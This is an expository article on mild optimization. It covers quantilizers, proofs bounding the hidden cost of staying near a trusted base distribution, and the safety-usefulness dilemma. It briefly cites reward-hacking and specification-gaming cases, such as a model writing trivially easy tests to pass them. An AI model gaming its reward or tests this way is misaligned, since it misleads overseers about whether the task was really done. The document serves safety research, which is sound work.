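# Formal Bounds on Safety and Capability in Mild Optimization

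## Mild optimization and the dilemma between safety and usefulness

Mild optimization means building AI systems that pursue a goal well but not to the extreme. The case for this restraint is that the goal a designer writes down is nearly always slightly wrong, and a system that optimizes very hard for a slightly wrong goal tends to reach outcomes where the error is largest. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) listed mild optimization among eight open research problems. They wanted systems whose plans are clever enough without being "maximally clever", and noted that many AI systems at the time were mild only because they were weak.

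Researchers have proved theorems about several designs of this sort. These typically show that a system can do only limited harm if its behavior stays close to behavior people already trust, such as the ordinary conduct of a competent human. But a system restricted in this way may not be able to do much better than the human. This renews an old worry that an AI restricted enough to be safe won't be useful enough to be worth building.

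### Why maximizing a proxy goes wrong

Suppose someone tells an AI system to make money on the stock market and gives it no other instruction. Some of the plans available to it would make a fortune through a market crash. The designer would hate those plans, but they may score highest because the score measures only money. The system could choose one without malice or malfunction, since its designer built it to find the highest-scoring plan. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this example to introduce the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted range of actions.

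The score, called the proxy utility and written U, only approximates what the designer wants. The hidden cost, written c, is the harm that U leaves out, so the true value of an action a is U(a) − c(a). Taking c to be zero or positive means assuming that U can overstate an action's true value but never understate it.

The general phenomenon is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, quote his 1975 wording, that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control, and distinguish four forms. The regressional form is fairly benign. A basketball team picked by height alone will disappoint, because height and skill correlate imperfectly and the selection favors height that comes without skill. In the extremal form, the correlation itself breaks down beyond the ordinary range.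 Profit may track what the owner wants quite closely among everyday trades, but not at all among plans that move the whole market. The causal form is the mistake of acting on a proxy that does not cause the goal, such as carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In the adversarial form, other agents manipulate the proxy.

Mild optimization is mainly a response to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, which is hard to detect because weak optimization may not reveal it. The proxy looks fine until the system optimizes it strongly enough to leave the range in which anyone checked it.

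*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects real cases of this problem. In one, a learner raised its score in a boat-racing game by circling one spot to hit the same boost repeatedly, never finishing the race. Simulated creatures that evolved under a reward for speed grew long legs and fell over. In language model training, the proxy is a reward that developers build from human ratings, AI labels or automatic checks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimization moves a model toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the scores are least reliable.

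Still, an imperfect proxy is not necessarily dangerous. Under one definition, a proxy is "hackable" if it ranks at least one pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in the wrong order. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, this does not establish whether the policy a system ends up with does any harm. A definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is more relevant here. It applies when a proxy correlates with the true reward, but the policy that maximizes the proxy does worse, by the true reward, than a reference policy.

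### A trusted starting point

Mild optimization needs a reference of that kind because the mildness has to lie in how the system chooses, and simpler remedies change only its goal. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the example of asking an AI to paint one car pink, in the hope that it paints the car and stops. Capping the goal does not ensure this. A system that gets full marks for at least one pink car, and nothing for further cars, can still use enormous resources to raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. Adding a penalty for side effects does not help either if the system then minimizes the penalty as far as it can, because it will find any flaw in how the designer measured side effects.

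One approach to mild optimization starts from a base distribution D, a trusted probability distribution over actions. For example, D might assign each action the probability that a human would take it. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, trusting D doesn't require the designer to know that any particular action is safe, only that an action drawn at random from D is rarely very bad. A random draw is unlikely to pick one of these rare bad actions, but a search for unusual actions may find one.

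Given D, the designer can let the proxy utility steer the system while limiting how far it strays from D. MIRI gives the example of an AI tasked with curing cancer. Killing people with another disease would lower cancer rates, so that plan might score highly under a badly specified goal. A person trying to cure cancer would almost never do this, so D gives it very little probability, and a system that stays close to D is unlikely to choose it.

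Obtaining D is harder, because nobody can write down the distribution of sensible human actions explicitly. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes training a generative model on human behavior, for instance a language model on human text, and sampling actions from it. Even a perfect model of human behavior would not remove what Taylor and colleagues regard as the main problem with quantilizers. D has to be safe to sample from blindly, and it also has to contain good solutions often enough that a random draw from its top 1 percent will probably solve the task. Both conditions may hold for an easy task, but the second looks doubtful for a task that no human has come close to solving.

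### Measuring how far an agent departs

Stating a theorem about staying near the base distribution D requires a measure of distance. The most direct is the density ratio P(a)/D(a), which is how many times more likely an action a is under the agent's policy P than under D.

In a simpler version of the trading example, the system has only two possible actions. It can make an ordinary trade, or an aggressive trade that earns five times the profit but does great damage to the market. The proxy does not include this damage.

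| | Ordinary trade | Aggressive trade |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution D | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Agent's policy P | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Density ratio P/D | 0.91 | 10 |
| Proxy utility U | 1 | 5 |
| Hidden cost c | 0 | 100 |

Sampling from D gives an average proxy utility of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04 and an average hidden cost of 1. The agent's policy gives a proxy utility of 1.4 and a hidden cost of 10. A pure maximizer would always make the aggressive trade, for a proxy utility of 5 and a hidden cost of 100. The agent's expected hidden cost is ten times that of D, and ten is also its largest density ratio. That is no accident: an agent that makes no action more than ten times likelier cannot make the expected harm more than ten times greater, so long as hidden costs are never negative. (The policy in the table is in fact a quantilizer with q = 0.1, and the general version of this observation is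 the theorem that Taylor proved about quantilizers.)

Density ratios belong to single actions. The KL divergence condenses them into one number for the whole policy, by averaging the logarithm of the density ratio over the agent's own actions:

KL(P‖D) = Σ P(a) · ln(P(a)/D(a))

For the agent in the table, this comes to 0.90 × ln(0.91) + 0.10 × ln(10), or about −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. For the pure maximizer, it is ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. The divergence is zero when P and D are identical, positive otherwise, and infinite if the agent ever takes an action that has zero probability under D.

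KL divergence is an average of logarithms, so it can be small even when the density ratio is huge. Suppose the aggressive trade had a probability of one in a million under D, and the agent made it one time in a hundred. Its density ratio would then be 10,000, and the expected hidden cost would be 10,000 times that of D. The KL divergence would be about 0.082, lower than before. A designer who watched only the KL divergence would conclude that this second agent had stayed closer to the trusted source, even though its density ratio, the measure that matters for rare disasters, is much larger.

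### The dilemma

In both versions of the example, the departure from D that brings more profit also does more harm. MIRI concedes a similar, more general point in its announcement: agents that look for good but not maximally good strategies seem less likely to do anything extraordinary, "thereby reducing both the benefits and the risks" of very capable AI. The safety-capability dilemma is a much stronger claim, that a bounded AI design is either too weak to be useful or strong enough to be unsafe.

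The best-known advocate of the view that safety and usefulness conflict is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff and remarks that if all anyone needs is an object that does nothing dangerous, "a sponge is very passively safe". The argument is roughly that soon after one group can build an AI capable of destroying the world, several others will be able to, and some of them will be careless. A careful group that builds only a weak, harmless system has therefore not prevented anything. It has to use its system for a "pivotal act", something large enough to stop everyone else from building the dangerous kind. Yudkowsky's example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs, which is meant to show how much power is required and not as a plan. Yudkowsky concludes that "There are no pivotal weak acts",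 because stopping every other project takes a great deal of power and "nothing which can do that is passively safe in virtue of its weakness".

This argument uses a very particular standard of usefulness. An AI that only designed better drugs would count as useless by that standard, though almost any other would rate it extremely useful, so someone who rejects the race described in the opening steps can accept the rest of the argument without concern. The argument is also limited to AI that is safe "in virtue of its weakness". Yudkowsky disclaims any proof of impossibility in principle, and allows that a powerful system might be safe because of properties its builders had designed into it and actively maintained. The dispute over mild optimization is then about whether staying near a base distribution is such a property or just a form of weakness.

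The same essay applies a version of the argument to agents that may act only when a human overseer judges the action to be good. Yudkowsky argues that if people can foresee all the effects of a plan before the AI carries it out, then the AI is much weaker than people in that domain, and its plans cannot be pivotal.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built an agent close to this description in *MONA*. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for everything that follows from its actions, so the agent can learn long strategies that succeed for reasons no human understands. MONA trains each step only on the immediate reward plus the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The first step of a strategy that the overseer cannot follow therefore earns nothing extra. The researchers acknowledge that an agent trained this way would find it difficult or impossible to learn a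 move like AlphaGo's Move 37, which baffled top Go players in 2016 and turned out to be brilliant. They describe a frontier along which designers trade an agent's capacity for novel excellence against the strength of the evidence that its actions are beneficial.

The frontier between safety and usefulness has intermediate points, so a designer does not have to choose one or the other. Farquhar and colleagues maintain that their method, MONA, can exceed human performance, since judging a plan is easier than coming up with one. They also found a case in which the restriction made the agent more useful. A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write trivially easy tests. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward but did much better on high-quality held-out tests. When the proxy is bad enough, getting better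 at maximizing it does not make an agent more useful. However, the experiment used a small model and two-step tasks, which are far from anything Yudkowsky would call pivotal.

### What a theorem might show

Arguments like Yudkowsky's contain no equations. Whether the theorems on mild optimization can supply the missing mathematics depends on what they prove, and "bound" can mean at least three different things.

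A theorem might give an upper bound on the design's expected cost that holds for every hidden cost in a stated class. In the trading example, the bound is ten times the expected cost of D. The harm may never get that high. If the aggressive trade were harmless and all the hidden cost lay in ordinary trades, the agent would do slightly less harm than D.

A theorem might instead show that no other design has a lower guaranteed ceiling. The comparison has to hold something fixed, because a system that simply samples from D always has a lower ceiling than one that departs from it. Suppose the proxy utility is fixed at 1.4. Any policy that scores this well must make the aggressive trade at least a tenth of the time. If the designer knows only that the expected hidden cost under D is at most 1, all of that cost could come from the aggressive trade, so the rival policy could also face an expected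 cost of 10 or more. Carey's paper treats the two kinds of result separately. One theorem guarantees a quantilizer's performance, and another shows that no strategy with the same largest density ratio has a better guarantee. This optimality depends on what the designer knows, since a designer who finds out which trades endanger the market can forbid them and get a lower ceiling.

A theorem might instead limit performance by showing that no policy that obeys the restriction can score above a certain level. With density ratios of at most 10, no policy in the example can average more than 1.4, although an unrestricted agent could get 5. This kind of result bears on the charge of uselessness, which a bound on harm cannot settle. How tight the limit is depends heavily on D. If people made the profitable trade a tenth of the time instead of a hundredth, an agent under the same restriction could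 choose it every time and match the maximizer.

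## The cost bound for quantilizers and its proof

The trading agent that chose between an ordinary and an aggressive trade was a quantilizer, but a quantilizer has very little to do with only two actions. Suppose instead that a firm's traders choose among ten plans. D is how often they choose each plan, U is the profit, and c is the damage to the market. The system has access to D and U but not to c, which its designer doesn't know either.

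| Plan | Base probability D | Proxy utility U | Hidden cost c | Quantilizer's probability | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 20 | 50 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 12 | 2 | 0.30 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 10 | 0 | 0.40 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 8 | 2 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
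| 10 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns describe a quantilizer with q = 0.1. They are calculated by adding up base probabilities, starting with the most profitable plan and going down the table, until the total reaches 0.1. Plans 1, 2 and 3 contribute 0.08 in total, so only 0.02 of plan 4's base probability of 0.07 is included. Dividing each plan's contribution by 0.1 makes the contributions sum to 1 and gives the probability that the quantilizer chooses that plan. It never chooses the other six plans.

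Sampling from D earns 4.51 on average and does 1.0 of hidden damage. The quantilizer earns 11.2 and does 6.0. That is six times the damage, which is within the factor of ten that Taylor's theorem allows at q = 0.1.

### The definition

For any q above 0 and up to 1, a q-quantilizer chooses action a with probability

Q(a) = w(a) · D(a) / q

Here w(a) is the share of the action's base probability that fits into the top fraction q. Actions with utility above a threshold have w = 1, and those below it have w = 0. Actions exactly at the threshold fill the rest of the fraction, so that w(a) · D(a) sums to q over all actions. In the table, the threshold is a utility of 8, and plan 4 has w = 2/7.

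Published definitions differ slightly on ties. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities, while Carey lets the designer order tied actions freely and give each as much probability as allowed before moving to the next. If plan 5 also had a utility of 8, the first rule would give plans 4 and 5 probabilities of about 0.08 and 0.12, and the second could give the whole 0.20 to either of them. Both rules give the same average profit and keep every density ratio at or below 10, so the proofs below hold under either rule.

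At q = 1, the top fraction includes every action, so the quantilizer samples from D. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the actions that have some probability under D. With a short list of actions, this happens before q reaches 0. At q = 0.01, plan 1 fills the entire top fraction, so the quantilizer always chooses it.

### The bound

The proof has three steps. First, w(a) is never more than 1, so

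Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

In words, no action is more than 1/q times likelier under the quantilizer than under D. Second, multiply both sides by c(a). Hidden costs are zero or positive, so the inequality keeps its direction:

Q(a) · c(a) ≤ D(a) · c(a) / q

Third, add this up over all the actions. The left side becomes the quantilizer's expected cost and the right side becomes 1/q times the expected cost of D:

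E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c] / q

MIRI reports Taylor's result that with q = 0.1, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of D. With q = 0.01, it is at most 100 times. Only the second step of the proof requires costs to be nonnegative, so negative costs need separate treatment.

The proof does not use the proxy utility U. An agent that sampled from the *least* profitable tenth of the traders' plans would have the same guarantee, as would any other policy whose density ratios are at most 10. The ranking by U matters only for showing that the quantilizer earns the most profit of any policy with a given guarantee.

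The quantity q · E_Q[c] is the part of D's expected cost that comes from the top fraction q. In the table, the top tenth of the traders' behavior accounts for 0.6 of their average damage of 1.0, so the quantilizer's cost is 6, below the bound of 10. The remaining 0.4 comes from actions, or parts of actions, that the quantilizer leaves out. If all the damage came from the top tenth, the quantilizer's cost would reach 10. Goodhart's law gives reason to expect something like that, because the plans with the highest scores are the most likely to owe their scores to an error.

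The cost can also be binary. If c is 1 for any action that hands control to an unrestricted maximizer and 0 for every other action, the expected cost is the probability of handing over control. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid delegating its decisions this way if doing so is "bizarre" by the standards of D. The theorem supports a slightly weaker claim. If people would do it one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does it at most one time in 100,000.

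The guarantee applies to the exact distribution Q. Carey notes that using a sample of human behavior and training a model to approximate its top fraction both introduce errors it does not cover.

### Why the cap on density ratios is necessary

If the cost bound has to hold for every possible hidden cost, no policy can exceed the ratio 1/q, even on a few well-chosen actions.

Suppose a policy P exceeds the limit on some action a\*, so that P(a\*) > D(a\*)/q. Consider a hidden cost of 1/D(a\*) on that action and zero on all others. The expected cost under D is D(a\*) · 1/D(a\*) = 1. Under P it is P(a\*)/D(a\*), which is more than 1/q, so P violates the bound.

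For instance, suppose an agent chooses plan 2 half the time, while the traders choose it 3 percent of the time. The density ratio for plan 2 is 0.50/0.03, or about 16.7. If plan 2 had a cost of 33.3 and every other plan had a cost of 0, the expected cost would be 1.0 for the traders and 16.7 for the agent. If the agent sometimes takes an action that has zero probability under D, it has no finite guarantee, because the cost of that action can be arbitrarily large without adding to the expected cost under D.

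Limiting every density ratio to 1/q is therefore equivalent to limiting the expected cost to 1/q times that of D for all non-negative costs. But an agent that exceeds the density limit isn't necessarily harmful. One that always chose plan 3 would have a density ratio of 25 and do no damage, since plan 3 has no hidden cost. Its designer couldn't guarantee this, however, without a way of knowing that plan 3 is harmless.

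### Why no other policy earns more under the cap

Among all policies that obey the cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility. A policy may put a probability of at most D(a)/q on each action a, so it does best by filling the action with the highest proxy utility up to its limit, then the next highest, and so on. A quantilizer is defined as the policy that fills actions in this order until the probabilities sum to 1.

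To prove it, let M be the threshold utility and let P be any other policy that obeys the cap. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so subtracting the constant M from every utility does not change the difference between the two policies:

E_Q[U] − E_P[U] = Σ (Q(a) − P(a)) · (U(a) − M)

Each term on the right is zero or positive. For an action above the threshold, Q(a) is at the limit D(a)/q, so P(a) cannot be larger, and both brackets are at least zero. Below the threshold, Q(a) is zero, so neither bracket is positive and their product is at least zero. At the threshold, the second bracket is zero. So E_Q[U] is at least as large as E_P[U]. In the trading example, no policy guaranteed to do at most ten times the traders' damage can earn more than 11.2 on average.

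Carey's 2019 post *When to use quantilization* lists this among the three things Taylor proved. It credits V. Kosoy with the consequence that varying q traces out the whole frontier between proxy utility and guaranteed cost. The table below gives four points on the frontier for the ten plans. The guaranteed costs assume the designer knows that the traders do at most 1.0 of damage on average, and the last column is the profit minus the guaranteed cost.

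| q | Average proxy utility | Guaranteed limit on cost | Actual cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.51 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.51 |
| 0.4 | 7.18 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.68 |
| 0.1 | 11.2 | 10 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 100 | 50 | −80 |

A designer who wants more profit than the second column allows has to accept a weaker guarantee, find a better base distribution or learn something about where the costs lie. (How quickly profit can grow as q shrinks depends on D and U, and is a separate question.)

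### Quantilizing as a defense against the worst case

Taylor also gave a second derivation, which starts from Goodhart's law instead of a limit on cost. Let V be the true utility. The designer doesn't know V, but does know that the proxy is accurate on average over ordinary behavior:

E_D[|U(a) − V(a)|] ≤ k

Which policy has the highest expected true utility in the worst case, where V is the least favorable function consistent with this condition?

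Imagine an adversary who picks V after seeing the policy P and has an error budget of k to spend. The adversary would never make V larger than U anywhere, since that would use up budget in order to help the agent. So V = U − c, where c is zero or positive and E_D[c] is at most k. The most damaging way to spend the budget is to put all of it on the action with the highest density ratio. If that ratio is R, the agent loses k · R, and its guaranteed value is

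E_P[U] − k · R

By the argument above, the policy with the highest E_P[U] for any given R is a quantilizer, so the best policy overall must be a quantilizer for some q. The earlier theorem required the assumption that hidden costs are non-negative. Here that follows from the argument, because the accuracy condition uses an absolute value. Knowing only that overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel under D would not be enough.

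A designer who knows k can also use this reading to choose q. With k = 1, the last column of the table is highest at q = 0.4, where the guaranteed value is about 4.68. The quantilizer then includes every plan with a profit above 4.68 and leaves out every plan below it. The same rule holds in general, because adding an action raises the guaranteed value only if the action's own utility is above that value. If k were under 0.08, it would be best to take plan 1 every time. If k were above 4.51, even copying the traders would have a negative guaranteed value, and an agent with the option of doing nothing (worth zero) should take it.

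The obvious concern is how to determine k. Carey defends the assumption by arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but ought not to leave out mistakes that the teacher makes frequently. That seems reasonable for a competent person doing a familiar job. It gives a reason to think k is small, but it doesn't provide a value to use in the formula.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. They defined an agent's regret as how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knows the true reward. They proved that if any true reward can occur with any error, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Their proof pairs each possible world with one in which good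 and bad states are swapped and the errors are changed so that the agent observes the same rewards. Any policy therefore loses in one world what it gains in the other.

In their example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. The robot might suspect that this reward is false and bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the cake reward is the false one.

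Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that the observed reward is never off by more than a small amount, but rejected this assumption because all of their examples violate it. Taylor's condition is much weaker. With k = 1, the proxy may be wrong by up to 100 on plan 1, because the traders choose that plan only 1 percent of the time.

### Why a single best action loses the guarantee

A more familiar way to combine usefulness with caution is to give every action a score for utility plus a bonus for being typical, and then take the action with the highest total. For example, an agent might maximize

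U(a) + λ · ln D(a)

where a larger λ puts more weight on typicality. This looks like a smooth compromise between maximizing and imitating, but in the trading example it is nothing of the kind. For any λ below about 5.3, the agent always chooses plan 1, with a density ratio of 100. For any λ above that, it always chooses plan 7. It then earns 4, which is less than the traders earn on average, and still has a density ratio of 5. A quantilizer with the same largest ratio (q = 0.2) earns 9.1.

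The agent always settles on one fixed action, which is a problem because a policy that takes action a every time has a density ratio of 1/D(a). This ratio is large whenever there are many actions to choose from, even if a is an ordinary choice. If D spreads its probability evenly over a million actions, every fixed choice has a ratio of a million. If the actions form a continuum, such as the possible angles of a steering wheel, any single action typically has probability zero under D, and there is no finite bound. Carey knew of no published method for combining imitation with reinforcement learning other than variations on a weighted sum, and warned that such methods can lose an unlimited amount when the reward is wrong. The objection applies to methods that settle on a single action. Penalizing the whole policy for its KL divergence from D produces a randomized policy, which needs its own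 analysis.

The same reasoning answers a question raised on the forum LessWrong in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* If the highest-scoring actions are the suspicious ones, the agent could instead sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or just take the action at the 99th. Taking one action brings back the problem of the fixed choice. Sampling from the band is less drastic, but on paper it is still worse than sampling from the whole top tenth. It puts the same total probability on 9% of D instead of 10%, so the largest density ratio rises from 10 to 11.1, which weakens the guarantee. The average profit in the trading example also falls, from 11.2 to 10.2.

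In fact the change would reduce the actual damage from 6.0 to 1.1, because it removes plan 1. The theorem's bound doesn't reflect this improvement because it is meant for a designer who has no idea where the hidden costs are, and for whom plan 3 is as likely to be harmful as plan 1. A designer who has good reason to think that the disasters are at the very top of the ranking should exclude the top plans.

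According to one reply to the LessWrong question, removing the top actions can be optimal if the proxy gets worse faster than Taylor's condition assumes. A designer who knew the full distribution of the proxy's errors could calculate the best percentile and always take the action there instead of choosing at random. According to the same reply, the best percentile is sometimes quite sensitive to small mistakes about that distribution.

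## How much performance a given rise in risk can buy

For the firm with ten trading plans, moving from q = 1 to q = 0.01 multiplies the guaranteed limit on damage by 100 but the average profit by only 4.4. In other tasks, the same change in q can raise average utility by a larger or smaller factor, depending on how D spreads its probability over good and bad actions. But if utility is never negative, its average cannot grow by a larger factor than the limit on damage.

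### The ceiling on performance

The proof of the cost bound works for any quantity that is never negative. If the proxy utility is such a quantity, putting U in place of c gives

E_P[U] ≤ E_D[U] / q

for every policy P whose density ratios are at most 1/q. An agent that makes no action more than ten times likelier can earn at most ten times what D earns, however intelligent it is.

In the trading example, this ceiling is 45.1 at q = 0.1, but the quantilizer, which is the best policy allowed, earns only 11.2. It falls short because the top tenth of the traders' behavior produces only a quarter of their profit (1.12 of 4.51). The quantilizer would reach the ceiling only if the traders earned nothing the other nine times out of ten. Harm is more likely to reach its ceiling, because competent people earn something on most days but may do all their harm through a few high-scoring plans.

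The ceiling also depends on where the scale has its zero. If a plan can lose up to m, the inequality applies to U + m instead, and the most an agent can earn is (E_D[U] + m)/q − m. For example, a firm that breaks even on average and never loses more than 5 on a plan could earn up to 45 at q = 0.1, whereas applying the inequality to U directly would wrongly give a ceiling of 0.

### Gains on four kinds of task

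A quantilizer's expected utility is the average of U over the top fraction q of D. How fast this average grows as q shrinks depends on the shape of the distribution of U.

Suppose first that U is uniform between 0 and 1. The top fraction q runs from 1 − q to 1, so its average is 1 − q/2. At q = 0.1 the average is already 0.95, so further risk can raise it by at most 0.05.

If U follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the average of the top fraction q of actions is φ(z)/q standard deviations above the mean, where z is the threshold those actions exceed and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. This keeps growing as q shrinks, but slowly, roughly as √(2 ln(1/q)). For example, suppose heights in a population are normally distributed with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm. A random pick from the tallest tenth is 187 cm on average, from the tallest hundredth 194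 cm, and from the tallest thousandth 199 cm. Doubling the 12 cm gain from choosing among the tallest tenth would take a density ratio of about 1,700 instead of 10.

In a Pareto distribution, which often fits quantities like wealth, a few outcomes account for much of the total. The chance that U exceeds x falls off as x^−α, and for α above 1 the top fraction q averages (1/q)^(1/α) times the overall mean. Raising the cost limit a hundredfold therefore raises average utility tenfold when α = 2, and 53-fold when α is about 1.16, the value at which the top fifth of outcomes holds four fifths of the total. As α falls toward 1, utility comes closer to rising in proportion to the cost limit.

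Finally, an action might either succeed or fail, with a success rate of p under D. The quantilizer then succeeds with probability p/q if q is greater than p, and with certainty otherwise. As q falls to p, performance rises in proportion to the limit on cost. The table uses p = 0.001.

| q | Limit on cost, as a multiple of D's | Uniform: average U | Normal: standard deviations above the mean | Pareto (α = 2): multiple of D's mean | Success rate |
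|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.95 | 1.75 | 3.2 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.995 | 2.67 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.9995 | 3.37 | 32 | 100% |

For a uniform or normal score, the first tenfold rise in risk improves the expected score more than any later one, so a cautious designer gives up little by stopping there. This doesn't help on a task where nearly all the value lies in rare successes. All of these gains are in the proxy, U. If U has a heavy tail because the scoring is sometimes badly wrong, the large gains in the Pareto column come mostly from those errors.

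A trained system may not achieve even the calculated gain. Carey trained neural networks to imitate the top-scoring fraction q of human demonstrations on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately poor proxy. In one, the proxy scored a hopping robot for leaning forward, while the true score depended on how long it kept going and how far it got. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation on the true score, but those with larger q did not. In the other two tasks (a car in a valley and a pinball game), the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. In the pinball game, even the proxy score showed no clear trend as q shrank. In all three tasks, however, the quantilizers did better than the agents that maximized the proxy.

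### Making a rare success likely

To succeed with probability s at something that D achieves with probability p, any policy needs a density ratio of at least s/p on some action. If p is one in a billion and s is 0.9, the ratio must be at least 900 million. Making such a success nearly certain therefore means accepting a limit on expected cost that is nearly a billion times D's.

A limit that high usually rules nothing out. Suppose people acting normally cause a disaster once in a million actions. Multiplying that rate by 900 million gives 900, and no probability can exceed 1, so the theorem allows disaster every time. To guarantee a disaster rate below 1 percent, the designer would need to know that ordinary behavior leads to disaster less than once in 90 billion actions, and it is hard to see what evidence could establish that.

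More generally, if D causes a disaster with probability r, the agent's disaster rate is guaranteed to be at most s · r/p, where r/p is the number of disasters per success in D. In the same example, raising D's success rate to one in a hundred would lower this limit to about 0.009 percent, with the disaster rate and the required 90 percent success rate unchanged. For the limit to be low, disasters in the base distribution have to be much rarer than successes, but the distribution doesn't have to be extremely safe in absolute terms.

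The actual disaster rate may be far below the limit. If disasters are no more common among successes than among failures, selecting for success doesn't make them more likely, even with a density ratio of a billion. But the designer would need a reason to believe that disasters are no more common among successes, because the theorem allows for the case where every disaster looks like a success.

### Best-of-n sampling

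A simple way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw n actions from D and keep the one with the highest proxy utility. This is best-of-n sampling, which developers use to improve the output of language models. For a language model, D is the model's distribution of answers, and U usually comes from a second model trained to rate them. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes best-of-n sampling as one of the most widely used methods of its kind.

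Best-of-n has the same cap on density ratios as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. To return action a, the procedure must draw a at least once. Each draw produces a with probability D(a), so the chance that at least one of n draws does is at most n · D(a). Therefore

P(a) ≤ n · D(a)

and the expected hidden cost is at most n times that of D. Nothing in this argument depends on how the procedure chooses among the draws. Even an adversary who always picked the most harmful of ten drafts could not raise the expected harm above ten times its level under D.

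Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived the exact probabilities. If no two actions tie, then

P(a) = F(a)^n − F⁻(a)^n

where F(a) is the chance that a single draw from D scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. (The winner scores no higher than a only if all n draws do, which happens with probability F(a)^n.) The difference between F(a) and F⁻(a) is D(a), so when each action is individually rare, the density ratio is close to n · F(a)^(n−1). For the best of 10, that is 10 at the very top of the ranking, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a ratio of 10 throughout the top tenth and zero everywhere else.

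Best-of-n therefore has a less sharp cutoff than the quantilizer, and about 35 percent of the time the best of 10 samples comes from outside the top tenth. For the ten trading plans, best-of-n earns 10.1 and does 5.9 of damage, while the quantilizer earns 11.2 and does 6.0. Best-of-n can never earn more than the quantilizer with the same cap, but it comes close on most distributions.

| Distribution of U under D | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Best of 100 |
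|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1: average | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| Normal: standard deviations above the mean | 2.67 | 2.51 |
| Pareto (α = 2): multiple of D's mean | 10 | 8.9 |
| Success with p = 0.01: success rate | 100% | 63% |

The gap is largest in the last row, because a hundred draws, each with a one in a hundred chance of success, often contain no success. An exact quantilizer avoids this by drawing until it finds an action that passes a threshold, a procedure that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If a fraction w of D passes, each passing action has probability D(a)/w of being chosen, which makes the procedure a quantilizer with q = w. It takes 1/w draws on average, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 typically needs about as much computation as best of 100, though an unlucky run can take much longer.

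The same researchers nevertheless found that best-of-n achieves a better tradeoff when KL divergence measures the departure from D. The best of 10 has a KL divergence of at most ln(10) − 0.9, or 1.40 nats, while the quantilizer with q = 0.1 has 2.30 nats. This is consistent with the quantilizer being optimal for a given largest density ratio, because best-of-n puts less of its probability where the ratio is largest.

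### When more sampling makes the result worse

The bound on hidden cost rises with n, but that alone doesn't show that the real output ever gets worse. Huang and colleagues proved that it can. They compared best-of-n with a better target policy whose largest density ratio is C. When n is at least C, the true reward of best-of-n falls short of the target's by at most, up to a constant factor,

R · exp(−n/C) + √(n · ε²)

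where R is the maximum reward and ε² is the proxy's average squared error under D. The first term shrinks as further draws make it likelier that the sample contains a good answer. The second grows because the draws also turn up more answers that the proxy overrates. They constructed problems in which the loss really does grow at the rate of the second term, apart from logarithmic factors, so a designer cannot always make up for a rare success by sampling more.

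The second term grows with the square root of n, more slowly than Taylor's limit, because it rests on a different assumption. Taylor's condition limits the average error, while this one limits the average *squared* error. The corresponding limit on a quantilizer's hidden cost is

E_Q[c] ≤ √(E_D[c²] / q)

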